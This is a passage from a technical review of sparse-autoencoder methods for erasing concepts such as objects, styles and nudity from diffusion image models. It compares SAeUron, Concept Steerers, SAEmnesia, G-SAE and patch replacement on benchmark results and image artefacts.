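In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained one autoencoder for objects and another for styles. To choose where to attach them, they disabled Stable Diffusion's cross-attention blocks one at a time and looked for the block whose removal most damaged the objects or the styles. Each autoencoder used BatchTopK, with 20,480 latents and an average of 32 active per image position. The training activations came from 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps.

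To find the latents for a concept, the researchers compare images with and without it at each denoising step. They use much the same score as RIEBench: a latent's share of the total activity on images with the concept, minus its share on the others. The method selects only the highest-scoring latents, one per style and an average of 1.9 per object. During generation, whenever a selected latent exceeds its average value over all the comparison images, the method replaces its value zᵢ with

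zᵢ′ = γaᵢzᵢ

where aᵢ is the latent's average value at that step on images with the concept, and γ is a negative number. The decoder then turns the latents back into an activation, and the method adds the reconstruction error back.

This is a much stronger intervention than ablation. Suppose a latent averages 2 on images with the concept and has the value 3 at some position. With γ = −5, its new value is −5 × 2 × 3 = −30. This changes the activation by −33dᵢ, while ablation would change it by −3dᵢ. Cywiński and Deja tuned γ separately for each object and chose values from −1 to −30.

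SAeUron averaged 97.85 on styles, higher than any of the nine earlier methods. On objects it averaged 83.69, second to SalUn, a fine-tuning method that scored 94.28. Later studies that ran SAeUron's public code report 82.29. The method also depends on the autoencoder's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on half of the styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for those styles and 51% for the others.

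### Concept Steerers

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, intervene before the image network runs. They train a TopK autoencoder on the activations of the text encoder, then encode a short description of the unwanted concept, such as a list of words for nudity. If x is the activation for the user's prompt and x_C the activation for the description, the image network receives

x′ = x + W_dec(λ · encode(x_C))

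with λ = −0.5 for nudity. The encoder runs without its TopK step here because that step can discard information needed for both erasure and image quality. Nobody has to choose latents by hand, and the same autoencoder works for any image model with the same text encoder.

The main test used I2P, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged about 837 images (17.8%) from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 17 (0.36%) with steering. The best competing method left about 21 flagged images, and a plain negative prompt, which specifies what to leave out of the image, left about 35. The autoencoder had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the I2P prompts.

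Steering the model to erase concepts did little damage to safe images. When 22 people compared steered and unsteered versions of 50 safe images, they preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the unsteered version 44.9%. Steering added 0.14 seconds to the roughly three seconds needed per image.

The formula subtracts the same vector whether or not the prompt involves the concept. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) first checks whether a prompt contains a target concept, treating a low reconstruction error as a sign that it does, and leaves all other prompts unchanged.

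### Using labels to bind a concept to one latent

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may split a concept among several latents, so a user who wants to erase it has to search for the right group of latents as well as the right intervention strength. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labels during training to concentrate each concept in one latent. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the prompt that produced each training image already names its object and style.

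The researchers start from a trained autoencoder and assign each concept the latent with the highest SAeUron score. They then continue training with an extra loss for each concept c present in the image:

−log σ(v_c)

Here v_c is the pre-activation of the assigned latent, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when v_c is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3, so training makes the latent respond strongly to its concept. This term does not stop the latent from responding to other concepts as well, so the full loss also includes an L1 penalty and a term that discourages object latents and style latents from being active together. The terms have to be balanced carefully, because the model produced only white images when the researchers gave the label terms about three times their final weight.

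SAEmnesia averaged 91.51 on objects, compared with 82.29 for SAeUron. The two were almost equal on styles, where one latent was already enough. SAEmnesia also needed less tuning, with seven strengths to try per object instead of 210 combinations of strength and number of latents.

However, labels did not separate similar concepts. In both SAeUron and SAEmnesia, cats and dogs had the same most active latent at ten of the denoising steps. Erasing many objects at once also still damaged other concepts. With nine objects erased, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy was 92.4%, but the classifiers recognised the remaining concepts only 60.9% of the time. SAeUron did worse on both, at 64% and 48.4%.

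Guided sparse autoencoders (G-SAE) use labels in a similar way. Härle et al. designed them for language models, and Cassano et al. later adapted them to Stable Diffusion. To erase a concept, the Stable Diffusion version subtracts a multiple of the concept's decoder direction wherever the concept's latent is active, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. It averaged 89.94 on objects.

Supervision makes sparse autoencoders somewhat less general. SAEmnesia covers 70 labelled concepts, and erasing another requires either retraining it or using the existing latent that fits best. When trained on half of the styles, SAEmnesia had an unlearning accuracy of 53% on the other half, hardly better than SAeUron's.

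### Activations outside their normal range

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found a serious fault in SAEmnesia and similar methods. Three of SAEmnesia's inventors took part in the study, which compared activations before and after erasure with SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE and the autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo.

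At a typical erasure strength for each method, between 19% and 84% of the activation values fell outside the range of the original values. The lengths of the activation vectors changed even more: they normally cluster around 100, but some reached 1,000 after erasure. For G-SAE and SDXL Turbo, almost no vectors had a normal length. The rest of the network was never trained on such activations, so its response to them is unpredictable.

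A vision-language model detected artefacts such as grey blobs, ghostly outlines and nearly uniform pictures in 57% of images made with SAeUron and 49.8% of those made with SAEmnesia, compared with 2% of images from Stable Diffusion without intervention. Weaker interventions caused less damage but often failed to remove the object.

The latents still located objects well. Maps of their activity were scattered in the early, noisy steps and concentrated on the object as the image formed. AxBench showed the same gap between detecting a concept and controlling it in language models. The gap also appeared in RIEBench, where deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

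### Replacing patches

Cassano and colleagues therefore use the latents only to find the object. A position p counts as part of the object if any of the concept's latents exceeds its average value there. The method marks these positions and their immediate neighbours with Mₚ = 1, and all others with Mₚ = 0. It then computes

x′ₚ = (1 − Mₚ)xₚ + Mₚx_q

where q is a random unmarked position in the same image. Every vector in the result is one that the model has just produced, so its values stay close to the normal range, and there is no strength to tune.

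Replacing the neighbouring positions matters because information about an object spreads beyond its outline. SAeUron's unlearning accuracy was 49% when the method replaced only the detected positions and 85% when it also replaced their neighbours. Random replacements also erased objects more reliably than replacements taken from the nearest unmarked patch, perhaps because nearby patches still contain traces of the object.

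The table gives the results for erasing objects, in percent. The last column averages the three UnlearnCanvas scores with the share of images free of artefacts.

| Method | Artefacts | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Average | Average with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0 | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 | 72.47 |
| With patch replacement | 16.3 | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 84.35 | 84.19 |
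| SAEmnesia | 49.8 | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 | 81.18 |
| With patch replacement | 15.5 | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 93.45 | 91.44 |
| G-SAE | 43.1 | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 | 81.69 |
| With patch replacement | 22.5 | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 95.33 | 90.88 |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 61.0 | 13.92 | 85.55 | – | 49.74 | 46.15 |
| With patch replacement | 8.0 | 14.41 | 86.06 | – | 50.24 | 64.16 |
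| SalUn (no autoencoder) | – | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 | – |

The ordinary average rises by only about two points for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, even though the share of spoiled images falls by more than two-thirds. Unlearning accuracy falls slightly for both, and some of the earlier successes may have been ruined images in which no classifier could have found the object. SAEmnesia beats G-SAE on the ordinary average, but G-SAE is slightly ahead when the score also counts artefacts.

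Even when a study measures image quality, averaging can hide poor results. *SAEmnesia* reports a combined FID of 56.15, which is the mean of 1.14 for styles and 111.16 for objects.

On SDXL Turbo, neither version of the erasure achieved much, however clean the images were, since the unmodified model would average 50 on the two available scores. These figures are less reliable than the others because the classifiers were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

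### Human ratings and failures

People found artefacts in SAEmnesia's images more often than the vision-language model did, but less often in the other images. In a sample of 150 images, a majority of 18 raters found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, 10% of those with patch replacement and none of the unmodified model's. The vision-language model found them in 39.5%, 14% and 10%, respectively.

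In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images from SAEmnesia with and without patch replacement, giving 1,183 judgements. They preferred patch replacement in 885 and plain SAEmnesia in 42, so patch replacement won 95.5% of the judgements that weren't ties. But in 231 judgements, about a fifth of the total, the rater called both images bad.

The benefit also varied between objects. With SAeUron's latents, patch replacement cut the artefact rate for "Birds" from 98% to 3.9% and for "Bears" from 74.5% to 5.9%. For "Dogs" it fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for "Humans" it stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the latents detect each object, which matters because patch replacement can't work if the latents mark the wrong positions.

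SalUn, a strong competitor that uses no autoencoder, fine-tunes the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept so that the model draws a randomly chosen concept instead. Its average of 94.28 on objects is the second highest in the table. G-SAE with patch replacement scores about one point higher, which is within the reported uncertainty of ±1.1. The comparison includes no artefact rate for SalUn, so it does not show which method gives better pictures. An autoencoder has the practical advantage that one dictionary can serve many concepts, while SalUn needs new fine-tuning for each.

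### Explicit content

The other common test counts exposed body parts in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. The table gives the number of detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Negative scaling | Patch replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 18 | 21 |
| SAEmnesia, one latent | 47 | 27 |
| SAEmnesia, two latents | 9 | 7 |
| No erasure | 743 | 743 |

These counts can mislead in the same way as unlearning accuracy, because a detector finds no body parts in a ruined image. With negative scaling, 98% of SAEmnesia's images had artefacts, and patch replacement reduced this only to 39.7%. SAEmnesia's reported FID of 14.72 does not reflect this damage, as it is close to the unmodified model's 14.04. About half of the 743 detections were of bellies, armpits and feet, so the counts also include more than nudity.

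Limiting the size of the intervention is another way to keep activations near their normal range. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL. It subtracts the decoder directions of ten selected latents per block, but limits the average change at each step to 20% of the activation's size. On 142 I2P prompts, the number of images with any detection fell from 59 to 1, in which feet were detected. The best competing method left 16.

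Adversarial prompts, which an attacker optimises to bring back an erased concept, can recover much of the erased content. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) tests whether changing a few latents can also recover it.
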